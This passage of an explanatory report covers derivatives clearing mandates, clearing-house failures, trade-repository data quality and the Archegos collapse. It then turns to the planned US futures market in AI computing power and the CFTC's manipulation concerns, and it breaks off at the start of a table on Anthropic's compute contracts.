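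Many users of swaps do not have to clear them. In the United States, non-financial companies and banks with assets of up to $10 billion may opt out when they use a swap to hedge a business risk. The Treasury exempted foreign-exchange swaps and forwards in 2012. Companies in the same group can often trade with each other without clearing. The EU exempts non-financial companies and small financial firms whose trading is below set limits, and it gave pension funds a temporary exemption that lasted until 2023.

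Ordinary companies are exempt mostly because clearing could leave them short of cash. An airline with a floating-rate loan might use a swap to fix its interest costs. If rates fell, the swap would lose value. With clearing, the airline would owe variation margin the same day but save money on the loan only gradually, over years, so it could run out of cash while still solvent.

### How much of the market moved

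Clearing houses' share of interest-rate derivatives rose from 24% in 2009 to 62% in 2017, according to *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), an evaluation by the Financial Stability Board and three other international bodies. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), by the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, reports shares of 78.8% for interest-rate derivatives and 70.2% for credit default swaps at the end of 2025.

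These figures are not quite comparable. When two dealers clear a $100 million swap, novation replaces it with two $100 million contracts, while an uncleared swap remains one, so counting contracts exaggerates the cleared share. The largest possible correction for this lowers ISDA's estimates to 64.9% for interest-rate derivatives and 54.0% for credit default swaps. The 62% for 2017 looks like a corrected figure. If so, most of the move to clearing happened within eight years of the G20 agreement, and the share has grown only slightly since.

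New trades give a clearer picture of the effect of standard terms. In the first half of 2026, dealers cleared 87.9% of the interest-rate derivatives reported in the United States, measured by notional value, according to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026). The second-quarter figures by product are much further apart:

| Product | Share cleared |
|---|---|
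| Main North American credit indices | 99.3% |
| Forward rate agreements | 99.1% |
| Overnight index swaps | 96.4% |
| Fixed-for-floating interest-rate swaps | 95.9% |
| Other index credit derivatives | 33.9% |
| Other interest-rate derivatives | 16.3% |

The last two rows include options and customised contracts, which are harder to price and sell. Of the "other" interest-rate derivatives traded in those three months, $11.4 trillion stayed outside clearing houses. Dealers clear 63.7% of credit derivatives on single borrowers and similar contracts, although the CFTC's mandate covers only the indices. Clearing can evidently spread without a mandate when the contracts are standard enough.

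The 2018 study found that capital rules, margin rules and the mandates together gave large dealers and their more active clients good reason to clear. Clearing also rose for some contracts with no mandate at about the time regulators began to require initial margin on uncleared contracts. The timing suggests that cost mattered as well as legal compulsion, though the study also relies on surveys, which it notes may suffer from selection or reporting bias.

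Small firms had much weaker incentives to clear swaps centrally. Most users of swaps are not members of a clearing house and have to go through a bank that is. The bank has high fixed costs and tends to pass them on through minimum fees, which are expensive for a firm that makes only a few trades a year. Some smaller clients told the FSB that they had trouble finding any bank to clear for them.

Banks also complained about the leverage ratio, a rule that limits a bank's total exposure however safe its assets are. The rule gives them no credit for the initial margin their clients post, which makes clearing for clients less profitable. Five banking groups held more than 80% of client margin for cleared interest-rate swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. If one of them failed, its clients would all need a new bank at once, and the other banks might not want them. So clearing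 reduced the dealers' exposure to one another but left many smaller firms dependent on a few of those dealers.

### Nasdaq in 2018 and nickel in 2022

Clearing houses have failed, though rarely. One in Paris closed in 1974 after sugar prices collapsed, and one in Kuala Lumpur failed in 1983 after members defaulted on palm oil contracts. In October 1987 Hong Kong closed its stock and futures exchanges for four days while the government and banks arranged a rescue of the company that guaranteed futures trades.

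Nasdaq Clearing, in Stockholm, is the best recent example of a clearing house whose members paid for someone else's default. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity derivatives on his own account, had bet that the gap between German and Nordic power prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by about 17 times its usual daily change, and Aas could not pay the margin he owed. Nasdaq invited only four firms to bid for his portfolio. The loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq covered €7 million from its own capital and took €107 million from the other members' default fund, about two-thirds of the fund. The members had to refill it within days. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for shortcomings in its risk management.

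Lehman's portfolio was far larger, but its default cost the other members of LCH.Clearnet nothing. Dozens of banks traded the swaps that Lehman held, so LCH.Clearnet could hedge them quickly and sell them at competitive prices. Aas held a very large share of a small market, so few firms could take over his contracts. The clearing laws include a liquidity test for this reason, but the test applies to the contract as a whole and may not account for the size of one member's position.

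In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) angered many of its users by cancelling a day of nickel trades to prevent defaults by members of its clearing house. The Chinese producer Tsingshan had bet heavily on a fall in the price of nickel. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the price up, Tsingshan and others rushed to buy. On the morning of 8 March, nickel passed $100,000 a tonne, having closed at about $48,000 the day before. The LME calculated that its clearing house would have to ask members for almost $20 billion in margin and that several of them would default. It stopped trading and cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion.

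Firms that had sold nickel at the high prices lost their profits. Two of them, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, sued and lost in the English courts, which found that the LME had acted within its powers. The financial regulator later fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor preparation. The contracts were futures-style, not swaps, but the clearing house dealt with them the same way.

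The nickel episode exposed two weaknesses. Variation margin prevents debts from building up, but in a crisis it can also require enormous payments from firms that may be able to pay later but not by the deadline. The LME also did not know how large Tsingshan's bet was, because most of it was in bilateral contracts with banks. It has since made its members report such positions every week. A clearing house has data only on the contracts that its members clear, so it may badly misjudge a member or client whose largest positions are elsewhere.

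### The mandate for US Treasuries

The United States is now extending compulsory clearing to the much older market in its government bonds. In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules covering outright sales, known as cash trades, and repos. In a repo, one party sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, which is in effect a short-term loan with the bond as security.

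In February 2025 the SEC delayed both Treasury clearing deadlines by a year. In *A Welcome Extension on US Treasury Clearing*, O'Malia (2025), who runs ISDA, called this the minimum the industry needed, because of unresolved operational and regulatory problems. The deadlines are now 31 December 2026 for cash trades and 30 June 2027 for repos (SEC, *Treasury Clearing Implementation*). Mondaq's *The Desk* (2026) reports that Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge, said in September that the SEC did not currently intend another delay. It also cites an industry survey in which just over half of respondents had funded projects to prepare for repo clearing, up from 38% in 2025, so many firms still have a lot to do.

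The SEC requires each clearing house to make its members clear qualifying trades, rather than imposing the duty on every trader. National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN?* explains that the mandate for cash trades covers a member's trades with registered dealers and those on platforms where the operator buys from one side and sells to the other. Until now, one side of such a platform trade could clear while the other stayed bilateral, so half of the risk was hidden from the clearing house. Central banks, governments, international financial institutions and individuals are exempt.

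The repo mandate is broader, because it applies to almost any repo in which one party is a member of a clearing house. Hedge funds and money managers usually trade with a member, so most of them will have to clear too. Mondaq's *Sponsored Repo And US Treasury Central Clearing* (2026) describes the most common solution, in which a bank submits its client's trades and guarantees the client's performance. The client then deals directly with the clearing house but, unlike a full member, does not have to share in losses from other members' defaults.

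On 30 October 2026 the SEC (2026) exempted some repos with foreign counterparties, within limits, and some between a member and its own affiliates. It had already eased the netting problem that Duffie and Zhu describe. Many funds hold Treasury bonds against an opposite position in Treasury futures, which a different clearing house handles, so they had to post margin on both as if the risks were unrelated. In April the SEC (2026) allowed certain customers to offset the two positions, which only clearing members could do before.

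The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation was the only clearing house for Treasuries until the SEC approved rivals owned by CME in December 2025 and by ICE in February 2026. It still handles most of the business. Regulators and members have not settled who would pay if a very large member failed. In September the SEC put off a decision on a new fund to protect a Treasury clearing house against a member's bankruptcy (Corso 2026, *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*). Smaller brokers had complained that they would be paying to insure the largest members.

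## How swap trades came to be reported to repositories

When the G20 leaders called for clearing in September 2009, they also agreed that firms should report their privately negotiated derivatives to trade repositories. A repository only records contracts, so it can include ones that no clearing house would accept. This makes it finance's nearest equivalent to a register of training runs. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found that most of the 24 jurisdictions it covered had rules requiring firms to report most trades in these derivatives.

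The Dodd-Frank Act requires firms to report every swap, cleared or not. The EU's rules, which are part of EMIR, also cover derivatives traded on exchanges. Firms there began reporting in February 2014.

### What firms report

A report identifies the two parties and describes the contract, including its type, its notional value and the date it ends. By 2020 the EU form had more than 100 fields. The firm must report again whenever it changes or ends the contract, and must also update the contract's market value every day unless it is one of the smaller non-financial users. The repository therefore has a history of each contract and a list of the contracts open at the end of each day.

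In the EU a report is due by the end of the next business day. The CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020) set the same deadline for American swap dealers and gave one more day to most other firms that report off-platform trades. Before that, dealers had to report as soon as their technology allowed. The longer deadline gives them time to check a report before sending it.

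In 2025, 184,000 firms sent 13.8 billion reports of new, changed, revalued or ended contracts, according to the *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. On an average day, the firms had 35.6 million contracts open.

Most of the data in repositories is confidential, and even officials see only what their jobs require. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, can see every trade, but the EU's energy agency sees only contracts on energy and emission allowances, and a central bank sees mainly positions in its own currency. American repositories do publish details of individual trades, but without the parties' names.

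### Codes for the firm, the trade and the product

A hedge fund might have a $100 million swap with each of two banks. If one bank reports its client as "Blue Lake Capital" and the other as "BLC Partners", a computer adding up the fund's positions counts two clients with $100 million each. The legal entity identifier (LEI), a code unique to one company worldwide, prevents this. About 330,000 entities in 189 countries had one by the end of 2014. But a group that trades through ten subsidiaries has ten LEIs, so officials also need to know who owns whom. The FSB recommended adding that information.

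The unique transaction identifier (UTI) is a code for a single trade. If both parties report a $100 million swap under different codes, it looks like two swaps worth $200 million in total. When the Financial Stability Board (FSB) compared repositories' totals with other market statistics, it found signs of such double-counting. Some firms also had to report the same trade in more than one country.

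The unique product identifier (UPI) shows what kind of contract was traded. One authority told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that, without the UPI, officials had to infer which contracts were basis swaps, in which both sides pay floating rates.

Governments began collecting reports before they had agreed on two of these three codes, the UTI and the UPI. In November 2014, nine months after European firms started reporting, international regulators set up a group to standardise them. The CFTC adopted the international UTI in 2020, and the EU introduced the UPI in 2024. In the meantime, firms filed billions of reports that officials struggled to add up.

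The CFTC also used the firms that report swaps to spread the LEI. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Overhauls Swaps Reporting Rules* (2020), a bank or other financial firm that reports a swap must get an LEI for any counterparty that lacks one, or give the counterparty's name to the CFTC.

### One report or two

In the United States only one party reports a swap, usually the dealer, while in the EU both do. Euromoney's *European regulators battle with derivatives reporting* describes the industry's complaint that two-sided reporting creates extra work and increases the risk of duplicates and omissions. Basar (2015) reported in *Esma Holds Firm on Double-Sided Reporting* that ESMA kept the requirement anyway.

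When both firms report a trade, each report can be checked against the other. A repository first pairs the reports, using the codes for the two firms and the trade, and then matches them by comparing the other details. If a bank reports a notional of $100 million and its client reports $10 million, the reports will pair but not match, and an official will know that at least one is wrong.

American repositories receive only one report of each swap, so they have no second report to check it against. Dodd-Frank required them to confirm the data with both parties, but the CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020) made the reporting party responsible for checking the data instead. At set intervals, that party must compare the repository's data on its open swaps with its own books, correct any errors and keep a log. This will catch a report that the repository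 lost or garbled, but not a mistake in the party's own books, because the report will contain the same mistake.

The two reports on a trade do not always come from separate sources. EU firms may pay someone else to report for them, and banks must now report for their small non-financial clients. If a bank fills in both reports from the same records, the reports will match even if the records are wrong. Brazil avoids this problem by filling its repository from the system that holds the legal contracts, so there is only one version of each trade.

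### How many reports matched

The early results in Europe were very poor. *Reporting for Duty* (Rundle) says that months after reporting began, repositories could match as few as 3% of trades in some asset classes. The Risk.net article *Counterparty risk, EU securitisation and Emir problems* gives a pairing rate of 55% for 2016. *Pairing and matching rates EMIR* (Wilkes, 2019) reports that in February 2019 repositories had paired 86% of reports on average and matched 40%. ESMA disclosed these figures at the request of the journalist, Samuel Wilkes.

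ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021), its first public review, gave much lower figures. The share of open contracts that ESMA could pair rose during 2020 from about 40% to 53%, which left around 20 million unpaired. The 86% was an average of figures that the repositories had calculated themselves, so the difference is not evidence that pairing got worse, but it does suggest that a regulator should run its own test.

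The 2020 review also found:

- **Missing reports.** On a typical day, firms had reported 3.2 to 3.7 million open contracts with counterparties that had reported none with them. This was 8–9% of the contracts that ESMA could check.
- **Different counts.** Pairs of firms that had both reported contracts with each other disagreed about the number by a total of 2.5 to 3 million. One firm might list 1,000 separate trades while the other combined them into a single position.
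- **Old valuations.** Between 4 and 11 million contracts had no valuation from the past month. Hundreds of thousands had last received one between 2015 and 2018, probably because many had ended and nobody had told the repository.
- **Inflated totals.** In the summer of 2020, one firm's incorrect reports greatly increased the number of open equity contracts at one repository. ESMA had it fixed by late September.

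Some of the missing reports were not violations, because some firms reported contracts that they did not have to, and EU countries disagreed about what counted as a derivative. But ESMA could estimate the number of missing reports only because EU law required both parties to report each contract. If American dealers had left out the same share of their swaps, the CFTC would have had no second set of reports to check against. A low matching rate is embarrassing for a regulator, but it is also useful information that a one-sided system cannot provide. Neither system reveals a contract that both parties conceal.

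Early American data had serious problems too. In *Beware the Commodity Swap Data Swamp*, DeFrancesco quotes a manager at a swap dealer who, more than four years after reporting began, called the commodity data "completely unusable". The CFTC does not appear to publish an annual count of errors like ESMA's, so it is hard to judge how well its 2020 rules have worked.

### After the 2024 rewrite

In 2024 the EU replaced its reporting format. Every firm now uses the same electronic template, and every contract without a standard securities code has to have UPI. ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) measures the share of records with each type of error:

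| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No paired report from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| Outdated valuation | 25% | Under 5% |
| Missing or implausible end date | About 11% | About 2% |

Missing valuations took longer to fix. They passed 25% in the spring of 2025 before falling to around 10%.

Measuring from mid-2024 exaggerates the improvement, because firms had only just switched to the new format and were making mistakes as they learned it. Even so, unpaired reports were far rarer at the end of 2025 than in ESMA's 2020 count, although ESMA has since changed its method. The European Central Bank still considers poor data a significant obstacle to using the reports fully.

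ESMA also credits officials who contacted the worst offenders. Eighteen national authorities approached 86 firms about 228 problems, and a year later the firms had at least halved the incorrect records for 149 of those problems (65%). Errors more than halved across the whole market in the same period, so some of these firms would probably have improved anyway. Fines can't explain much of the improvement, because in 2024 national authorities imposed only two penalties for bad EMIR reporting in the entire EU, with fines totalling €90,000.

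### Officials who can use the data

The FSB found in 2015 that many authorities had never handled such detailed data and were still developing the skills and software for it. Some were waiting for the data to improve before they committed to the work. Waiting was understandable but probably a mistake, since people who use data find errors in it. ESMA's users reported 87 problems in 2020.

The reports have been most useful when officials had a specific question. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023, national supervisors used them to check derivatives markets almost daily. When investors worried about European banks in 2023, supervisors looked up who had sold credit default swaps on them. ESMA used the data to estimate how many firms would have to clear their trades under different thresholds, an estimate that would otherwise have been largely guesswork.

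These tasks need people who know both the market and software. In the second half of 2020, ESMA sent national authorities a list of 2,309 suspicious values. Some turned out to be correct, but only someone who could ask the firm could tell which.

### Trades that cross borders

A bank in London can sell a fund in New York a swap on a Chinese company's shares, and officials in each place may see only part of the fund's business. In 2015 the FSB found that no foreign authority had access to the data that firms reported to American repositories under US rules. US law required a foreign regulator, before getting access, to promise to cover certain legal costs for the repository and its American regulator, which most governments could not do. Congress removed that condition a month after the FSB's review.

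The EU required a foreign country with its own repositories to sign an international agreement before that country's regulators could look at European data directly. Some American authorities doubted that they had the power to sign one. At that point only two foreign authorities, both Australian, had direct access to EU repositories.

Privacy laws also kept names out of the reports. ISDA listed 20 jurisdictions, including France, Switzerland and China, where naming a counterparty in a report to a foreign repository might be illegal. Some regulators therefore let firms hide the name, which made it impossible to add up one company's positions. FSB members agreed to remove these barriers by June 2018 and to stop letting firms hide names in new reports by the end of that year.

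### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, a family office (a company that invests one family's money), had almost $10 billion at the end of 2020. On 26 March 2021 it failed to pay margin to several banks. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse and $2.9 billion at Nomura. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) used repository data to reconstruct what happened.

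Archegos had bet on a handful of companies through total return swaps. In this kind of swap, the bank pays its client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. The client puts up only a deposit, so if the deposit is 20%, $100 million supports a bet of $500 million. Credit Suisse's average deposit from Archegos fell to 7.5% in 2019, and at that rate $100 million would support a bet of more than $1.3 billion.

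Almost nobody could see the total:

- Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos but not about the other banks' swaps.
- Investors and the companies themselves saw the banks as shareholders. American law makes an investor disclose a stake of more than 5%, but it did not count swaps.
- The SEC received no report on Archegos as a fund, because family offices are exempt. It also received no reports of the swaps. Dodd-Frank had ordered reporting in 2010, but the SEC's rules for swaps on single shares took effect only on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after the default.

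The EU's reporting duty was already in force and did not exempt family offices' trades. Eight EU firms from six banking groups had reported hundreds of swaps with Archegos. Their reports showed Archegos's positions growing by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021, with five stocks making up 80% of its bets on rising prices. A week before it defaulted, its reported swaps on one stock covered more than 3% of the shares available for trading, or nearly twice the average daily trading volume.

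UK banks had reported most of Archegos's trades in the EU data until the end of 2020, when Brexit ended their duty to report there. EU officials could no longer see those trades when Archegos began its fastest expansion weeks later. The SEC later alleged that Archegos's shares and swaps together had amounted to more than half of the shares in five companies.

If a repository had held all the trades, officials would have had a good chance of noticing the danger, since they could have searched for Archegos's LEI and added up its positions. But they would have needed a reason to look, and the worst of the growth took about two months. ESMA published its analysis 14 months after the default, when officials already knew which name to search for. If any European authority noticed the partial data at the time, it did not prevent the losses.

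According to the Risk.net article *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), only supervisors could see reports on individual firms, so the banks would have learned nothing directly from the repository. Risk officers in the article doubted that the data would prevent a repeat. A supervisor could still have pressed the banks it oversaw to demand larger deposits. ESMA notes that even an extra charge for concentrated positions might have been too small unless each bank knew what Archegos had bought through the others. In December 2021 the SEC proposed making investors publicly disclose very large positions in such swaps, which would have given the banks that information without access to the repository.

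## The planned futures market in computing power

No law requires contracts for computing power to be cleared, but every futures contract on an American exchange has to go through a clearing house. The compute futures that CME, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and a smaller company called Architect announced in May 2026 would therefore put a central counterparty behind compute contracts for the first time. By the start of December, none of the three had permission to begin trading these futures in the United States.

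### A month's rent of one chip

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new market, explains that each CME contract covers 730 hours of one chip, an average month of continuous use. One contract tracks the rental price of Nvidia's H100, and another tracks that of the newer B200. Traders could take positions up to three years ahead.

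The contracts would settle in cash against an index from the data company Silicon Data. If a buyer agreed to $2.50 an hour and the index finished at $3.00, the buyer would receive 50 cents for each of the contract's 730 hours, or $365.

The planned contracts differ mainly in the index they use. CME's contracts follow Silicon Data's figures for on-demand rentals, which customers take without a long commitment. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Silicon Data collects prices from around 100 sources. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, would use an index from the start-up Ornn that counts only completed rentals. ICE also plans a second set of contracts, whose index adjusts quoted prices for local electricity costs.

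Another start-up, Compute Desk, supplies Architect's index, drawing on private rental contracts. Architect also wants to let traders exchange a futures position for real capacity. The two sides would negotiate the cluster's size, location and start date.

### Hedging a thousand chips

Suppose a small cloud company owns 1,000 H100s and expects to rent them all out next June. The current rent and the price of June futures are both $2.50 an hour, a figure invented for this example. The company sells 1,000 June contracts, one for each chip, which together cover 730,000 chip-hours.

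If rents fall to $2.00, customers pay the company $1.46 million, and the futures bring in another $365,000. If rents rise to $3.00, customers pay $2.19 million and the company loses $365,000 on the futures. It ends up with $1.825 million either way, so it can safely promise its lender a fixed repayment.

The hedge works this well only if the company's own rents move with the index. For each hour it rents out, the company receives:

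income per hour = agreed futures price + (own rent − index)

Traders call the difference in brackets the basis, and the danger that it will change is basis risk. The last two rows of the table show what happens when the company's rents fall further than the index, or fall while the index rises.

| Index in June | Company's own rent | From customers | From futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $1,460,000 | +$365,000 | $1,825,000 |
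| $3.00 | $3.00 | $2,190,000 | −$365,000 | $1,825,000 |
| $2.40 | $2.00 | $1,460,000 | +$73,000 | $1,533,000 |
| $2.70 | $2.20 | $1,606,000 | −$146,000 | $1,460,000 |

In the last row the company loses on both its chips and its futures, so the hedge leaves it worse off. This could happen if developers were competing for large, well-connected clusters while the company's slower network drove its customers away. The futures also don't protect the company against idle chips. If the index stayed at $2.50 but half the chips were idle, the company would earn $912,500 and the futures would pay nothing.

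A developer that rents in bulk has a similar problem with an on-demand index, because it usually reserves capacity months ahead at a negotiated price. A brief shortage might raise on-demand rents sharply without affecting the price of a one-year reservation.

### Whether one H100 is as good as another

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports Silicon Data's finding that the performance of rented Nvidia chips of the same kind can vary by as much as 38%. If the slowest chip does 38% less work in an hour than the fastest, then at $2.50 an hour, a job that takes 100 hours and costs $250 on the fastest chip takes 161 hours and costs $403 on the slowest. In a large training run, slow chips also delay the fast ones, which have to wait for their results. Silicon Data also sells performance tests, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the variation, but the finding is awkward for a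 company whose index is supposed to represent a standard product.

Carl Anthony, whose start-up is trying to define a standard unit of compute, told Transformer that the value of a data centre also depends on its memory, networking, cooling, location and software. The speed on a chip's specification sheet is little guide to any of these.

Oil and wheat vary too, and exchanges handle this by defining grades. Cahill suggests that a contract might one day specify "Grade A H200, U.S. East", with a set network, level of service and method of verification. Cash-settled futures can tolerate more variation than contracts for delivery, because no buyer has to accept an inferior chip, but the variation still leaves companies that use the futures with basis risk.

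Age is harder to deal with than quality. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so the longest CME contracts would run until the chip was about seven years old, when few people may still be renting it. An index based on a handful of rentals would be unreliable and easy to manipulate. The exchange would need rules for retiring an old chip and moving traders to its successor. Separate contracts for each chip model also divide the trading, so there may be few buyers or sellers for any one contract.

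### Bandwidth and electricity

Nobody can store computing time. A trader who expects oil to be expensive in June can buy some now and keep it until then, which ties the June price to today's and provides stocks for a shortage. An hour that a chip spends idle is lost, so traders cannot link present and future compute prices in this way or build up stocks. Two earlier markets had the same problem, and only one succeeded.

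Enron, the energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001, tried to make broadband capacity a tradable commodity and failed. The usual explanations are that telephone companies had laid far more fibre than anyone needed, and that the large carriers had little interest in helping Enron create a market. Electricity is as perishable as broadband capacity, but traders buy and sell enormous quantities of electricity futures.

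Cahill considers electricity the closest model for compute. In much of the United States, the grid operator publishes a price for each point on the network, called a node. Futures usually settle at the price of a hub, which represents a wider area. A factory can buy hub futures to protect itself against a general rise in prices, then use a separate contract called a basis swap to cover the difference between the hub price and the price at its own node. In a compute market, an H100 index could serve as the hub and each cluster would resemble a node. Dealers could then sell basis swaps to the small cloud company in the example.

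But a megawatt-hour in 2030 will be the same product as one today, and federal rules make electricity companies' prices public. No regulator requires cloud companies to publish what their customers pay, and they can sell to customers anywhere in the world. In both respects compute is more like bandwidth. Unlike bandwidth, chips are currently scarce, although two investors told Newcomer they had turned down deals partly because the shortage might not last.

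Even a successful electricity market can go badly wrong. Enron's traders helped create artificial shortages in California, where wholesale power costs rose by 800%. Einar Aas's ruinous trade in German and Nordic power was a very large basis bet, and Nasdaq Clearing's members had to help pay for it in 2018.

### The CFTC's questions

American exchanges may list only futures that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In August 2026 the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) asked whether compute futures could meet that standard. Its preliminary view was that most of the money in compute changes hands through undisclosed private contracts, and that compute may not yet be standard, interchangeable or widely traded enough. It asked how compute compares with other commodities in five respects:

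- whether anyone can store it
- whether there is a public record of transactions, and what share of trading the record covers
- how many producers there are, and how much the largest ones supply
- whether one producer's units can replace another's, or need adjusting for quality
- whether there is a price-reporting agency or an enforced standard method of measuring prices

The hardest questions are about who sets the prices. Some indices rely partly on cloud companies' own list prices. A company that had bought futures could raise its list price just before they expired. It could also move capacity to or from a marketplace that supplies the index, or make only the rentals that suited it while the index was collecting prices.

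The profit from pushing the index up could easily exceed the cost. In an invented example, a trader with 100,000 contracts, covering 73 million chip-hours, would gain $7.3 million if the index rose by ten cents. If the index depended on a million chip-hours of actual rentals, overpaying by ten cents for each would cost $100,000. A good index would discard suspicious prices and give little weight to any single company, but the example shows why the size of the market behind an index matters so much.

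An index based on actual rentals avoids false list prices, but companies can distort completed rentals too. David Wender, a former trader who works with Anthony, told Transformer that a cloud company could report a high price for its chips while secretly giving the customer a discount on storage. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, warns that related companies could rent to each other to create the appearance of demand.

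Some of the companies building this market have more than one role in it. Ornn publishes an index and also arranges rentals. Silicon Data does not arrange rentals, but the trading firm DRW backs it (CME Group, 2026) and plans to trade the futures that settle against Silicon Data's prices. None of this is evidence of misconduct, but DRW should have no access to the index before publication.

The CFTC also asked whether exchanges should have to obtain information from every marketplace and cloud company whose prices are used in an index. Kristin Johnson, a former commissioner, told Transformer that the agency itself has authority to supervise the financial side of an exchange but not technology firms.

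### The comment letters

By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Supporters say futures would let cloud companies and developers fix prices in advance and help lenders value the chips they accept as security. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without an American market, trading would move to scattered platforms or abroad. The firm would profit from approval because its crypto fund led an early investment in Ornn.

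Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reported that Ornn asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly while keeping the law's protections against manipulation. That request is reasonable if the problem is the design of particular indices. New rules would help more if no index can yet be reliable because the best evidence is in contracts that neither exchanges nor officials can see.

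The sharpest criticism came from an industry insider, Andrawes Bahou, who runs Compute Desk. He warned that someone is very likely to manipulate indices based on on-demand and short-term rentals, because those markets are small and it takes little money to move their prices. Bahou sells a competing index based on large reservations, so he stands to gain from the warning. It is still a good argument against settling a large futures market on prices from a small rental market, and the CFTC had raised the same concern.

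Compute Desk's approach has the opposite weakness. Large reservations are much more expensive to fake, but they are private, so outsiders must trust Compute Desk to have checked them. The CFTC asked whether it should allow a contract whose settlement price depends on data it cannot verify. An auditor with access to the underlying contracts could probably solve much of this problem, if the cloud companies and their customers agreed.

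### Postponed to 2027

CME had planned to begin trading on 5 October. On 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In a letter of 4 November, CME agreed to another 60 days, to 8 January 2027, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime, 金融界 reported a week later. The site also cites the Financial Times, whose sources said the extension would last at least 60 days and that officials wanted more meetings with the companies that produce the indices.

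The delay probably does not mean the CFTC opposes the idea. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (quoted in Larsen, Littman and colleagues, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, 2026).

In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the CFTC was putting CME's contracts through a long review while Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi is a prediction market, where people usually trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. It has weekly and monthly contracts on compute prices, and in July it began using them to publish forward curves (expected prices for future months) for the B200, H200 and A100.

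Duffy has a point about consistency, since traders could manipulate the price behind either product. But a contract that pays a fixed sum is a clumsy hedge for a cloud company, whose losses grow the further rents fall. Kalshi's curves also reflect its own traders' expectations, so their reliability depends on the trading behind them.

Trading has already begun outside the United States. Architect's exchange in Bermuda offers compute futures with no expiry date to non-American customers. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026) announced that professional traders could buy and sell cash-settled futures on a venue regulated in Cyprus. The contracts cover four Nvidia chips, the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and follow the price of reserved capacity. This somewhat supports Andreessen Horowitz's warning about business moving abroad. However, a new venue can attract very little trading, and American exchanges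 could win the business back if the CFTC approved their contracts soon.

### What the clearing house would know

Suppose the imaginary developer worried in the autumn that rents would rise before it could sign a contract for its 30,000 H100s. To hedge a full year of capacity, it would buy 360,000 contracts, one per chip per month. The clearing house would know how many contracts the developer's broker held, at what prices and with how much margin. Brokers must also tell the CFTC who holds large positions, so an official might well notice that an AI company had made a big bet on the price of H100s.

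But the developer would need the hedge only until it signed its rental contract in January. It would then sell the futures, about five months before the training run began on 1 June. A hedge fund betting on higher rents could hold the same position all summer. The clearing house could not tell which of them had access to chips, where the chips were or what they were being used for.

Checks on customers would not help much either. The CFTC asked what know-your-customer and money-laundering problems brokers would face with compute futures. The scheme that Egan and Heim propose for cloud companies would identify who was using the chips, but brokers' checks would identify only who was trading on chip prices.

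Other parts of the market would produce more useful records. If Architect's customers exchanged futures for real capacity, the paperwork would list a buyer, a seller, a cluster and a start date. If the CFTC made exchanges collect data from the cloud companies whose prices are used in an index, officials could learn about many ordinary rentals. But officials would still miss the biggest deals because, as Transformer points out, indices built on the prices of independent cloud companies leave out the largest AI developers' private contracts.

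Officials may already be receiving reports on some compute contracts through the trade repositories. In May 2026 the dealer FalconX announced what it called the first swap on the future price of compute, which tracks Ornn's H100 index. The Dodd-Frank Act's reporting duty covers swaps like this one. But the law does not count a sale of a commodity for later delivery as a swap if both sides intend delivery to happen, and an ordinary rental contract for chips should normally qualify for that exclusion. So if the developer hedged its rent with a swap, a repository would receive a report of the hedge but not of the contract that supplied the 30,000 chips.

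## Private compute contracts and compute that is never sold

The contracts behind most large training runs are private, and no clearing house or trade repository records them. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its own contracts in autumn 2026, because US law requires a company to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public.

*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest figures, from an amendment filed on 10 November. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion under purchase contracts and leases, most of it for computing. It owes $70.7 billion of this within 12 months of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so the payments due within those 12 months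 are slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate.

The table shows the largest deals. Most of the data comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), but the figure for Google is a later one from Rijo.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
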